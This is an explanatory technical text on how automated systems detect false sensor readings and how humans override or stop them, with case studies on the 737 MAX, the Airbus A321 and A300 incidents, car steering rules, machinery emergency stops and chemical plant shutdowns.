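Caps on size and repetition limit the damage a false reading can do, but the automation still acts on it, so engineers also try to catch false readings before the software uses them. How well this works depends on the number of sensors, whether they can fail for the same reason, and what the automation does when it finds a fault.

### One sensor

A computer with only one sensor can still detect that the sensor has stopped working. On the 737 MAX, each angle-of-attack vane sends an electrical signal to an air data unit, which monitors the circuit. If a wire breaks or shorts, the unit stops labeling the reading as valid, and the flight control computers don't use it. The FAA calls this a "detected failed" condition.

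A bent vane or a badly calibrated sensor can still have a working circuit, in which case the air data unit passes on a wrong reading labeled "valid". The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data. The original MCAS acted on such data in both accidents.

### Two sensors and a comparator

A comparator reports a fault if two readings differ by too much. The redesigned MCAS ignores the angle-of-attack inputs when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If the difference lasts for a set time, the software disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The comparator starts working once the flaps have retracted, which is also when MCAS could first act.

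Boeing could not set the limit much closer to zero, because two working vanes rarely agree exactly. Their parts have tolerances, and in a maneuver the air flows differently past the two sides of the fuselage. A tighter limit would switch MCAS off when nothing was wrong, while a looser one would let bigger errors through. Pilots also get an "AOA DISAGREE" message, but only when the gap exceeds 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A steady gap of 7 degrees would therefore disable MCAS without triggering the message. Before the accidents, the message worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

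Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but cannot show which sensor is wrong. Suppose the left vane reads 24 degrees and the right one reads 3. The left may be 21 degrees too high or the right 21 degrees too low, and the comparator measures the same difference either way. The software cannot identify the correct vane, so it stops using both.

After an electrical failure, the software can identify which vane has failed, so MCAS continues using the other one, with no second reading to check it against. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could issue only one command if one occurred.

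Errors too small for the comparator to catch go through a second filter. The software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. If one vane holds steady at 3 degrees while the other swings between 1 and 5, the result stays at 3. The result can rise only when both readings are above it, so a vane that reads a few degrees high cannot start MCAS on its own if the other vane is correct. The faulty vane can still delay the reset afterwards, because the result falls only when both readings are below it.

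### Three sensors and a vote

With three sensors, software can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two and keep working. One simple method is to use the middle reading. If the vanes read 3, 4 and 24 degrees, the software uses 4, and it would still use 4 if the faulty vane read 90.

The Airbus A321 has three vanes and uses a slightly different method. Its flight control computers average all three readings and reject any vane whose reading is too far from the average. As long as vanes 1 and 2 pass this test, the computers fly the aircraft using only those two and use the third as a check.

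Voting assumes that the majority is right. On 5 November 2014 the majority was wrong on an A321 that had left Bilbao, Spain, in the rain with 109 people on board. According to Germany's accident investigation agency, BFU (2015), vanes 1 and 2 froze at an angle of about 4.5 degrees eight minutes after takeoff, when the temperature was −35°C. That angle is ordinary for a climb, so nothing looked wrong at first.

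The A321 has a protection that lowers the nose when the measured angle of attack gets too close to a stall. The angle at which it acts falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, this threshold dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled all the way back and leveled off about 4,000 feet lower.

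About a minute after the protection activated, the computers rejected vane 3, the only one that was working. Averaging the three readings made this almost inevitable. If the working vane reads 1.5 degrees and the two frozen ones read 4.5, the average is 3.5, which is 2 degrees from the working vane and only 1 from the frozen ones. Whatever the true angle, the working vane is twice as far from the average as the two that agree.

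The computers were already flying on vanes 1 and 2, so rejecting vane 3 did not cause the dive. But it misled the technicians on the ground, because the aircraft's fault log named vane 3. They first suggested by text message that the crew switch off that vane's air data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, and nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the readings from all three vanes and suspected the other two. When the crew switched off air data unit 2, the flight control system changed to a mode without this protection, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. By then the pilots had been holding the stick back for most of an hour.

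### Why shared causes dominate

Ice had already stopped several vanes at once in 2008, when an Airbus A320 crashed during low-speed checks, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding its three vanes, and water got into at least two of them and froze in flight.

In 2012 every vane on an Airbus A330 became blocked during one climb. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, suspected the cone-shaped plates fitted with the sensors, according to its *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012). An earlier EASA safety directive had required similar plates on every vane of the A320 family. EASA withdrew that requirement.

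The effect of such common-cause failures is easy to estimate. Let *p* be the probability that a given sensor misleads on a given flight, and let *β* be the fraction of those faults that come from a cause affecting both sensors. The probability that both mislead together is then approximately:

*βp + p²*

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers two unrelated faults that happen to coincide. With *p* = 10⁻⁵ (one flight in 100,000) and *β* = 0.1:

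*βp* = 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶

*p²* = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

A shared cause misleads both sensors 10,000 times as often as coincidence does. An engineer who counted only coincidences would expect both sensors to mislead once in 10 billion flights, but the actual rate is about once in a million. The two terms are equal only if *β* equals *p*, which here means that one fault in 100,000 has a shared cause.

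A third sensor barely helps if the shared cause affects it too. There are now three pairs that could fail by coincidence, but the total is still about one in a million. What the third sensor does provide is the ability to carry on after a single fault:

| Arrangement | Software acts on a false reading | One faulty sensor stops the function |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 flight in 100,000 | – |
| Two with a comparator | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 56,000 |
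| Three with a vote | about 1 in 1 million | no, it carries on |

These figures are illustrative and somewhat pessimistic about shared causes. Two vanes bent by different amounts would give different readings, which a comparator could catch. Vanes that freeze together in a steady climb are more dangerous because they freeze at nearly the same angle.

Making each of two sensors ten times as reliable cuts the risk of both being wrong at once by only a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100 if their faults were unrelated. Cutting *β*, the share of faults that affect both sensors, from 0.1 to 0.01 achieves the same tenfold reduction with the original sensors. The same reasoning applies to any two checks that can fail for the same reason, including two AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

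### When switching off is acceptable

A comparator makes the automation stop more often than a single sensor would, because a fault in either sensor is enough to stop it. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the aircraft flies without the function. The MAX can land safely without MCAS, and in stall tests that the FAA had Boeing run, it met the rules both with and without MCAS.

On the A321, losing the stall protection solved the problem but left the crew without that safeguard for the rest of the flight. Airbus later told crews facing the same fault to switch off two of the three air data units, which deliberately disables the protection. This works only if the crew recognizes the fault, and in 2014 the pilots had searched their handbook and found no procedure that fit. EASA had warned in 2012 that, with blocked vanes, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from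 dropping. A manual fix seems inadequate for a fault like that. EASA's later directive, *Navigation* (2015), dealt with replacing the sensors.

The loss of a function can also go unnoticed. The crew in the 2008 crash did not know that ice had blocked the vanes. A system that switches itself off must therefore alert the crew at once, as the MAX comparator does with its warning light. If the aircraft cannot safely do without the function, two sensors are too few, because once they disagree, the software cannot rely on either reading.

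### Comparing a reading with the physics

When two sensors disagree, software can sometimes identify the faulty one by estimating what the reading should be. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of the climb. If the nose is 8 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 5 degrees, the angle-of-attack vanes should read about 3 degrees, so a vane that reads 24 is almost certainly faulty. Gyroscopes and accelerometers can supply the nose and climb angles, and ice on a vane does not affect them. Gusts make the estimate rough, so this check works better for large errors than small ones.

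Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system uses a related idea. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026 as part of the 737-10, the largest MAX, whose safety enhancements Boeing (2026) announced the same day. The system has five software monitors, which check whether each vane behaves as it should at particular moments. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of the situations they cover:

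- As the nose lifts at takeoff, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle.
- Once the airplane has built up enough speed, the vane should read near zero.
- After hitting a bird, a vane can jump to a very high angle and lose the electric current that heats it against ice.

The check at speed would presumably have caught the miscalibrated Lion Air sensor. The bird-strike check targets the kind of failure the NTSB thinks happened on the Ethiopian flight. These three checks are less likely to catch a vane that freezes at an ordinary angle during the climb, as on the A321, because the vane has already worked correctly at takeoff.

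When a monitor finds a fault, the software blocks the reading or replaces it with a default value to keep the bad data from corrupting other calculations. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message identifying the failed vane. The new system protects more functions than the 5.5-degree comparator, which protects only MCAS and speed trim. On a MAX without the new system, a bad vane can still distort the airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stall warning. The 737-10 also has a switch for silencing a false stall warning.

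*Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) calls the system a third source of angle-of-attack data, but describes it as software in existing hardware that monitors the two physical vanes, rather than a third vane. The software can identify a faulty vane without a vote among sensors, but there is no spare if both vanes fail.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for angle-of-attack failures and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one they found. This is encouraging, but such failures are rare, and Boeing does not say how many the search found. If there were 25, a system that misses one failure in ten would still have about a 7% chance of catching them all. Boeing also does not say how often the monitors would reject a healthy vane.

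The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two legal deadlines for the rest of the MAX fleet, both counted from the certification. After one year, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX unless its design has both the enhanced system, or an equivalent, and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without both. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the dates as October 2027 and October 2029.

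The restrictions cover aircraft registered in the United States, and Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Older aircraft need new wiring in the cockpit and the electronics bay, so Boeing began building the wiring into new aircraft in 2022. Canadian and European regulators, who pushed for the safety measures after the crashes, were still reviewing the 737-10 in early December 2026. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) report in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada expects to finish in early 2027.

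## How pilots and drivers take back control

If limits and sensor checks miss a fault, pilots can still take control by pushing or pulling against the automation, or by switching it off. The crew of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 tried both. Neither saved the aircraft, because the autopilot had meanwhile moved the stabilizer almost to its limit in the direction opposite to the crew's inputs.

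### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines flight 140 was arriving from Taipei with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand down the glide path, a radio beam that leads to the runway, and at about 1,070 feet accidentally triggered the go lever. This lever selects a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. It sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as a pilot's hand when reducing thrust, according to the accident report from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996).

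Thrust increased and the aircraft leveled off above the glide path. The captain pointed out the mistake and told the first officer to disengage the mode and push the nose down. Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which one, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the glide path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots tried to climb.

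On this aircraft, a firm push on the control column disconnected the autopilot's actuator from the elevators, so the pilot could move them freely, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer. Since the first officer's push kept the nose from rising, the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer further nose-up to get the climb it was programmed to fly. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3, close to its limit. The stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators, so moving it one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

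| Time after the go lever | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3° |
| 13 s | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | 5.3° |
| about 33 s | Stabilizer stops near its limit | 12.3° |
| 44 s | First officer disconnects both autopilots | 12.3° |
| 52 s | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° |
| 58 s | Captain takes over | 12.3° |
| 66 s | Captain decides to go around | 12.3° |
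| 100 s | Impact | – |

Disconnecting the autopilots stopped them from trimming the stabilizer but left it where it was. The first officer told the captain that the nose still would not go down. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust, which pitched the nose up more. The captain took over, still intending to land, then abandoned the landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose past 52 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 people.

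Once the autopilots were off, holding down the trim switch would have brought the stabilizer back. The captain used it only intermittently, probably without realizing how far out of trim the aircraft was.

### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

In most modes, the A300's autopilot would have disconnected when a pilot pushed or pulled the control column with about 33 pounds of force. Airbus had added this function after a 1985 incident. According to the NTSB (1994), it did not work below 1,500 feet in landing or go-around mode. The trim switches did nothing in those modes either. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of a trim switch three times while the autopilots were engaged.

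The crew may have had reason to think pushing on the column would work. Another function let pilots press on it to help the autopilot settle onto the glide path. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, and the commission thought the captain might have learned from them to expect a manual override. The A300 manual described overriding the autopilot as a protection against abnormal behavior but prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally. It gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart.

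The pilots also got little warning of the trim movement. The aircraft made a "whooler" sound when a pilot trimmed by hand, but not when the autopilot did. Airbus originally designed the sound for both cases. The British regulator asked for less of it during automatic landings, where it sounded too often, and Airbus removed it from all flight under autopilot. The remaining cues were a position indicator and two striped wheels beside the pilots' seats that turned with the stabilizer. A pilot looking for a runway from a dark cockpit was unlikely to notice either.

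The NTSB found that pilots could disconnect Boeing and Douglas autopilots at any altitude and in any mode. Depending on the design, they could do this by applying force to the column, using the trim switch or trimming manually. Some aircraft also had the column-operated trim cutoff that Boeing later disabled for MCAS.

### A fix that had not reached the aircraft

Ten months before the crash, Airbus had published a modification that made the autopilot disconnect at the same 33 pounds in go-around mode if the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", so China Airlines decided to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. None needed repair before the accident. The commission concluded that with the modification the autopilots would have disconnected and the aircraft would not have gone so far out of trim.

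Three similar incidents had occurred, in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the last, an Interflug Airbus A310 pitched up steeply while approaching Moscow. It climbed above 1,500 feet, where the crew's force on the column disconnected the autopilot. But the crew did not know the stabilizer's position, and the aircraft pitched up steeply twice more before they regained control. A disconnect triggered by force therefore has to act before much trim has built up, or come with a clear warning of the trim.

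After Nagoya, French regulators gave airlines 24 months to install the modification, and the FAA gave US operators 60 days. China Airlines finished the work in September 1994.

Airbus kept the 400-foot floor because it expected pilots to need only slight corrections that close to the ground. The NTSB objected that the stabilizer could still reach its limit before landing if a pilot fought the autopilot at low altitude. It recommended that a set force on the controls disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode, and the Japanese commission made a similar recommendation. Their concern seems well founded. A go-around often starts below 400 feet, and a pilot who then tried to hold the nose down would face the same trim movement as the crew at Nagoya.

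### What the rule now requires

The current US rule, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, dates from 2006. It requires that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when pilots apply an override force to the flight controls. The same requirement covers autothrust, which sets engine power automatically, when pilots override it with the thrust levers. They must also be able to move those levers without excessive force while autothrust is on.

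Dassault, the French business jet maker, objected to the FAA treating such an override as a normal event. It supported reasonable protections, but argued that the pilot in command is responsible for knowing the system and using it properly. The FAA replied in the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) that the result of an override has to be safe because pilots, whatever their training, do not always disconnect the autopilot first. They may need to avoid another aircraft immediately, or may want to "assist" an autopilot that seems to be doing a poor job.

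The accident record supports the FAA. In July 1996 the captain of an American Airlines MD-11 told the first officer to slow a descent that the autopilot was flying. The aircraft pitched abruptly, reaching 2.3 g, and then oscillated, injuring four people. The NTSB recommended that new autopilots be designed to prevent upsets when pilots move the controls by hand. In 1999 the pilot of a Greek government Dassault Falcon 900B pulled on the yoke before disengaging the autopilot. The system that gives the controls their normal feel had also failed, and the upset killed seven passengers, according to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006).

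At Nagoya the autopilot yielded too little, but an autopilot that suddenly disengages while a pilot is pulling hard can also cause an upset, because the pilot's force then moves the controls without opposition. The rule limits the disturbance when an autopilot disengages. Under normal conditions the disturbance must be minor, meaning the crew can handle it easily. In rare or abnormal conditions it may be larger, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

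The rule covers new designs and some design changes, so older autopilots can stay in service. The FAA estimated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents over 34 years, but acknowledged that the changes might not have prevented the earlier accidents.

### How hard a pilot should have to push

The rule sets no disconnect force. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which is non-binding guidance for manufacturers, recommends that the autopilot disengage when pilots apply enough force to show they mean to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the column while getting into a seat. The FAA has found 25 pounds suitable on some aircraft outside the approach. It has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds to reduce nuisance disconnections.

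A separate rule on handling, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.143 General* (2014), sets the 75-pound and 10-pound limits on the force a pilot applies, along with a one-handed limit. All three limits apply to flight tests of aircraft with conventional control wheels.

| Force on the column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10 lb | Most a pilot may have to hold for a long time |
| 25 lb | Disconnect force suitable on some types outside the approach |
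| 33 lb | Disconnect force on the A300 |
| 50 lb | Most a pilot may have to apply briefly with one hand |
| 75 lb | Most a pilot may have to apply briefly with two hands |

A pilot can exert either disconnect force with one hand, which matters because the other is often on the thrust levers. But both forces are well above the 10 pounds that a pilot may be required to hold for long. A pilot could apply 15 or 20 pounds to the column for a minute, get tired and never disconnect the autopilot.

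Lowering the threshold to 10 pounds would close this gap but cause more accidental disconnections. A disconnection during an automatic landing in fog could leave the crew to land by hand without seeing the runway. Raising the threshold would reduce accidental disconnections but make it more likely that a pilot will push against the autopilot without disconnecting it. The trade-off is hardest near the ground, where the crew has the least time to recover from either problem.

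The FAA's guidance deals with the gap by limiting what the autopilot does in the meantime. A sustained force below the threshold must not create a hazard, and the automatic trim should not run against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disengages. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a pilot pushes with a steady 20 pounds, the threshold is 25, and the trim runs nose-up at the Nagoya rate of 7 degrees in 18 seconds. Suppose too that each degree out of trim takes 8 pounds to hold once the autopilot is off. When it disengages after 18 seconds, the pilot needs:

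7 degrees × 8 lb per degree = 56 lb

This force is more than the one-handed limit, although the pilot had never pushed with more than 20 pounds before. If the trim had not moved, the pilot would have had no extra load to hold.

A manufacturer may also build an autopilot that stays engaged however hard the pilot pushes or pulls on the controls, as long as overriding it is safe. The designers must then consider what happens if the pilot suddenly lets go. Autothrust can work this way, letting the pilot move the levers by hand while it stays engaged, as with cruise control.

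Disconnecting the autopilot may take more force on the controls than moving the elevators. A pilot can therefore feel the aircraft respond and assume that the autopilot has disconnected, when it is still engaged and able to trim. This is a good reason to make the autopilot's status obvious.

### Warning before the autopilot lets go

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by correcting for it. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, the autopilot may keep the aircraft level by turning the controls further and further against the roll. When the autopilot reaches its limit or disengages, the aircraft can roll suddenly. Fuel imbalance or unequal engine thrust can have the same effect.

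The FAA's guidance asks manufacturers to consider an alert for these situations, an approach it calls "bark before bite". The alert should come early enough for the crew to take hold of the controls and disconnect the autopilot. The FAA prefers that the autopilot stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim, but if the design disengages it automatically, the alert must come first. Manufacturers must also keep the alert from going off too often. What happened to the A300's trim sound suggests why, since a warning that annoys people in one situation may be removed from others where they need it.

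### The disconnect button

A pilot who wants the autopilot off should not have to wrestle with it. The rule requires a quick-disconnect control on both control wheels, and another for autothrust on the thrust levers. The FAA's guidance describes how the autopilot button should work:

- A pilot can reach it with a thumb or finger without changing grip, and find it without looking.
- It works with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers.
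- Pressing it does not also move the wheel.
- Its position and design make accidental presses unlikely, and keep it clear of nearby radio and trim switches.

Designers also have to consider that a pilot may be holding the wheel far from its usual position or against a heavy force, and may need the other hand to press the button. The crew of flight 140 had to push hard on the wheel while dealing with the thrust levers.

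When controls are close to the pilot's hands, the pilot may press the wrong one. The Japanese commission thought the first officer at Nagoya might have mistaken the go lever for the autothrust disconnect button. The FAA warns in its guidance that pilots have confused these controls when switching aircraft types, and it encourages manufacturers to use similar layouts.

When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, nobody may be flying the plane. The rule requires both a visual and an audible warning whenever this happens, whether or not a pilot intended it. The sound must differ from every other warning in the cockpit. In its guidance, the FAA suggests that the sound continue until a pilot presses the disconnect button, re-engages the autopilot or silences the warning in another acceptable way. It should last long enough for the crew to notice without drowning out their conversation. Losing autothrust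 requires only a caution, which is the alert level below a warning.

### If the button fails

The rule requires manufacturers to assess how likely the autopilot or autothrust is to fail to disengage on command, and how bad the result would be. A disconnect button depends on contacts, wiring and often software. A fault in any of these might do no harm for years, then leave the crew unable to stop an autopilot that is flying them into the ground.

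If the assessment shows that the aircraft needs a second way to disengage the autopilot, the FAA's guidance is to check whether it is independent of the button, whether each pilot can reach it easily, and whether it could fail unnoticed. Acceptable alternatives include the autopilot's engagement switch, a bar on the control panel and the trim switch on the yoke. At Nagoya, the trim switch could not have been a backup because go-around mode had disabled it.

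Undetected failures matter most for the backup, because pilots use the main button routinely but may not touch the alternative for months. If it fails *λ* times per hour on average, and mechanics test it every *T* hours, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is about:

*λ* × *T* / 2

The division by two accounts for faults starting, on average, halfway between tests. As an invented example, suppose the backup fails once in a million hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already broken is then 1 in 2,000. If the main button fails on one flight in a million, both will be unavailable on about one flight in 2 billion. As with paired sensors, a shared cause would matter far more than two independent failures. A connector common to both that fails once in 10 million flights would raise the risk of losing both about 200-fold.

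The FAA does not accept circuit breakers as a way of disengaging the autopilot. It does not explain why in its guidance, but a breaker lacks most of the qualities the agency asks for in a disconnect control. Pilots have to find the right breaker among many, and it is often away from the flight controls and sometimes out of one pilot's reach. Pulling it may also cut power to other equipment.

Disconnecting an autopilot ends its commands but does not always detach its hardware from the flight controls. One commenter on the 2006 rule pointed out that many autopilots leave parts attached after they disengage, and that these parts could jam. The FAA agreed that this could happen but did not change the rule. It treats anything that stays connected as part of the flight controls, which must meet their own requirements on jams.

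### A switch for a false warning

Pilots may also need to switch off a warning. The stick shaker, a vibrating stall warning, went off falsely in both 737 MAX accidents. It moves no control surface, so it has no authority over the aircraft's path. But it is loud and strong, and a false warning can continue while the crew tries to find out what has failed.

Canada's regulator concluded that the noise and vibration of a false stick shaker affect pilots' ability to keep flying safely. According to Boeing, when the MAX returned to service in 2020, the regulator required the company to add a way to turn it off. On the 737-10, pilots pull a physical switch. Boeing's engineers present the switch as a backup to the new sensor monitors. If a bad reading gets past the monitors, the crew can stop the shaking and work through the checklist.

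False stall warnings also occur on aircraft other than the MAX. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed a safety directive for 737s in August 2026, after frozen sensor vanes caused false stick-shaker events on MD-90s, an older airliner.

Silencing the shaker, unlike disconnecting an autopilot, can deprive the crew of one of their strongest cues if the warning is real or a real stall develops later in the flight. Using the switch makes sense when other instruments show that the aircraft is not close to a stall, and the message that identifies the failed vane should help crews decide. A pilot who pulled it only because the shaking was distracting could make a dangerous situation worse.

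### Steering a car that steers itself

Drivers also need to be able to override automatic steering, often with less time than pilots have. A car drifting toward the next lane can hit something within a second or two, so the steering wheel has to work as the override. Under UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, a driver must always be able to override steering assistance by deliberate action, for example to avoid something in the road. Regulation No. 171 covers newer driver-assistance systems. Drivers using these systems must still supervise the car and be ready to intervene.

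UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane and the driver need not watch the road continuously. The driver's input at the wheel must override the automatic steering when that input exceeds a reasonable threshold, set to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold must include both a force and a duration, and take into account whether the driver appears to be paying attention.

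How long the driver applies force helps to distinguish a deliberate turn from a knock on the wheel, but waiting longer also delays a driver who is swerving to avoid a crash. A driver who has been reading may grab the wheel in alarm, or lean on it while reaching for something, with as much force as one who has seen an obstacle. An autopilot's force threshold cannot distinguish these cases, but a car that monitors its driver's attention can require more force from someone who is looking away.

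## Emergency stops and independent safety systems

Unlike an aircraft or a car, most factory machines do not need a person to take control when the automation disengages. If a packaging machine catches a worker's sleeve, it can simply stop, and a stationary machine is usually safe. The override can therefore be a button that stops everything. Designers can also tolerate an accidental press more easily than an accidental tug on a steering wheel, since the only loss is usually some production.

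### The emergency stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard. The standard covers all machines except hand-held ones and those that an emergency stop would not make safer.

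The emergency stop button must work at all times, in every operating mode, and take priority over every other function. This rule forbids a gap like the one on the A300 at Nagoya, where the trim switches did nothing in go-around mode. The only restriction on the button's priority is that stopping the machine must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or a mechanism for freeing trapped people.

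Pressing the button also sets a latch, and no start command has any effect on the stopped parts until someone resets the latch by hand. The reset must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it with the normal control. In the original MCAS, by contrast, releasing the trim switch was enough to trigger the next command.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, requires the button to stay down mechanically and to force the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. People can reset the button only where it was pressed, which puts them near the hazard. Long conveyors often have a pull cord instead of a button. The reset for the cord should be where the whole cord is visible, and workers must inspect the full length of the machine before using it.

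A button could also latch without stopping the machine, which would leave people believing it was safe while it was still running. EU machinery law forbids this. The European Commission's guide to the law for manufacturers suggests that, if both of a worker's hands might get caught, the stop control could be a pedal or a bar that other parts of the body can press.

Each button has a *span of control*, the section of machinery it stops. Normally this is the whole machine. Designers may divide a production line into several spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly, but people must be able to tell which section each button stops. The parts that keep running must not endanger anyone in a stopped section. For example, a conveyor must not keep pushing crates into a stopped packing area.

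ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first thinking about the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's hand in a press has no time to consider whether a sudden stop will topple a load. The designer has to address that risk in advance, mainly by choosing how the machine stops.

### Two ways to stop

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, its standard on the electrical equipment of machines. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European version, allows two of them for an emergency stop, with the choice based on a risk assessment. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.

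Category 0 suits a small, slow conveyor belt, which friction stops almost as soon as the motor loses power. The stop depends only on cutting the power, so little can go wrong. But Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* points out that the parts of a heavy machine keep moving until friction overcomes their momentum. This movement can cause or worsen an injury. The US electrical standard for industrial machinery allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision.

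Suppose a heavy drum spins 25 times a second and friction slows it by half a turn per second every second. If the power is cut, the drum takes 50 seconds to stop and makes 625 more turns. If its motor can instead brake ten times as hard as friction, a category 1 stop takes five seconds and about 63 turns. Control Design, a trade magazine, also recommends category 1 for unstable loads that could fall over, because the machine can slow down gradually.

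Category 1 relies on the motor and its electronics, which may be the parts that have failed. A timer that cuts the power after six seconds, even if the drum is still turning, would limit the damage. If the brakes had failed, the drum would then coast, as in category 0.

In a category 2 stop, the machine stops but keeps its power. *EN 60204-1* allows this in an emergency only where removing the power would create additional risks. For example, the power may be holding up a part that would otherwise fall, or feeding a magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a tool cuts it. A machine stopped this way must monitor itself and cut the power safely if it starts to move.

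*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of stopping powers, describes how shutting down a locomotive led to the deaths of 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer had parked an oil train on a slope with too few hand brakes to hold it. The train was stationary but not in a safe state, because it also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded.

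### Why a chemical plant needs a sequence

A chemical plant has the same problem on a larger scale. Perez explains that it holds material that is hot, pressurized or reacting, and that the running equipment keeps this material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can release the material or cause a runaway reaction.

In a hypothetical reactor, two liquids give off heat as they react. Cooling water carries the heat away, and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. Cutting all power stops the feed, but it also stops the cooling and the stirrer. The liquid already inside keeps reacting and gets hotter, which makes it react faster and produce more heat. A safe shutdown has to stop the feed first and keep the cooling and stirring going until the reaction has died down. The plant can release the remaining pressure and turn off the rest only after that.

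Shutting down several units together can create a hazard that shutting down any one of them would not. IEC 61511 is the standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Its first edition, IEC (2003), tells designers to look for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. Its example is several units venting gas at once to the same flare, the tall burner that disposes of the gas.

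Plants therefore build the sequence into a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic and valves designed to bring the plant to a safe state. It is one of several layers of protection. The ordinary control system keeps the process steady, and if it fails, an alarm gives the operators a chance to correct the problem. If they don't, the safety system acts. The next layer is a relief valve, which opens mechanically under pressure.

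Operators can misread an alarm. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure in equipment. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers. An automatic trip can act without a correct diagnosis from operators, but only if someone has foreseen the danger and fitted a sensor for it.

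The authority to order a shutdown by hand is also more restricted than the authority to press a stop button on a machine. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

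### From the pressure sensor to the valve

Engineers call an event that requires the safety system to act a *demand*. Suppose the invented reactor normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar, ten times that of the atmosphere. The alarm sounds at 13 bar, the safety system trips at 16 and the relief valve opens at 20. A demand might then go like this:

1. The control system fails and reduces the cooling water too much. The pressure climbs past 13 bar and the alarm sounds. The operators have ten minutes to restore the cooling, but they look for the fault in the wrong place.
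2. At 16 bar, a pressure sensor that belongs to the safety system sends a signal matching the trip point.
3. The *logic solver*, a computer reserved for safety functions, compares the signal with the trip point and cuts the current to a small magnetic valve.
4. Without current, the magnetic valve lets compressed air escape from the actuator of the main feed valve. The air had been holding the feed valve open against a spring, which now closes it.
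5. The logic solver also opens a separate cooling valve and leaves the stirrer running.
6. Once the reactor has cooled, the plant lowers the pressure. The feed valve stays shut, even if the pressure is back to normal, until someone resets the system.

The spring also closes the feed valve if a wire breaks, the power fails or compressed air is lost. According to Perez, most plants arrange their safety systems this way, although the standard does not require it. If a part does not move to its safe position when it loses power, IEC requires the system to detect the loss and have a backup supply, such as a battery.

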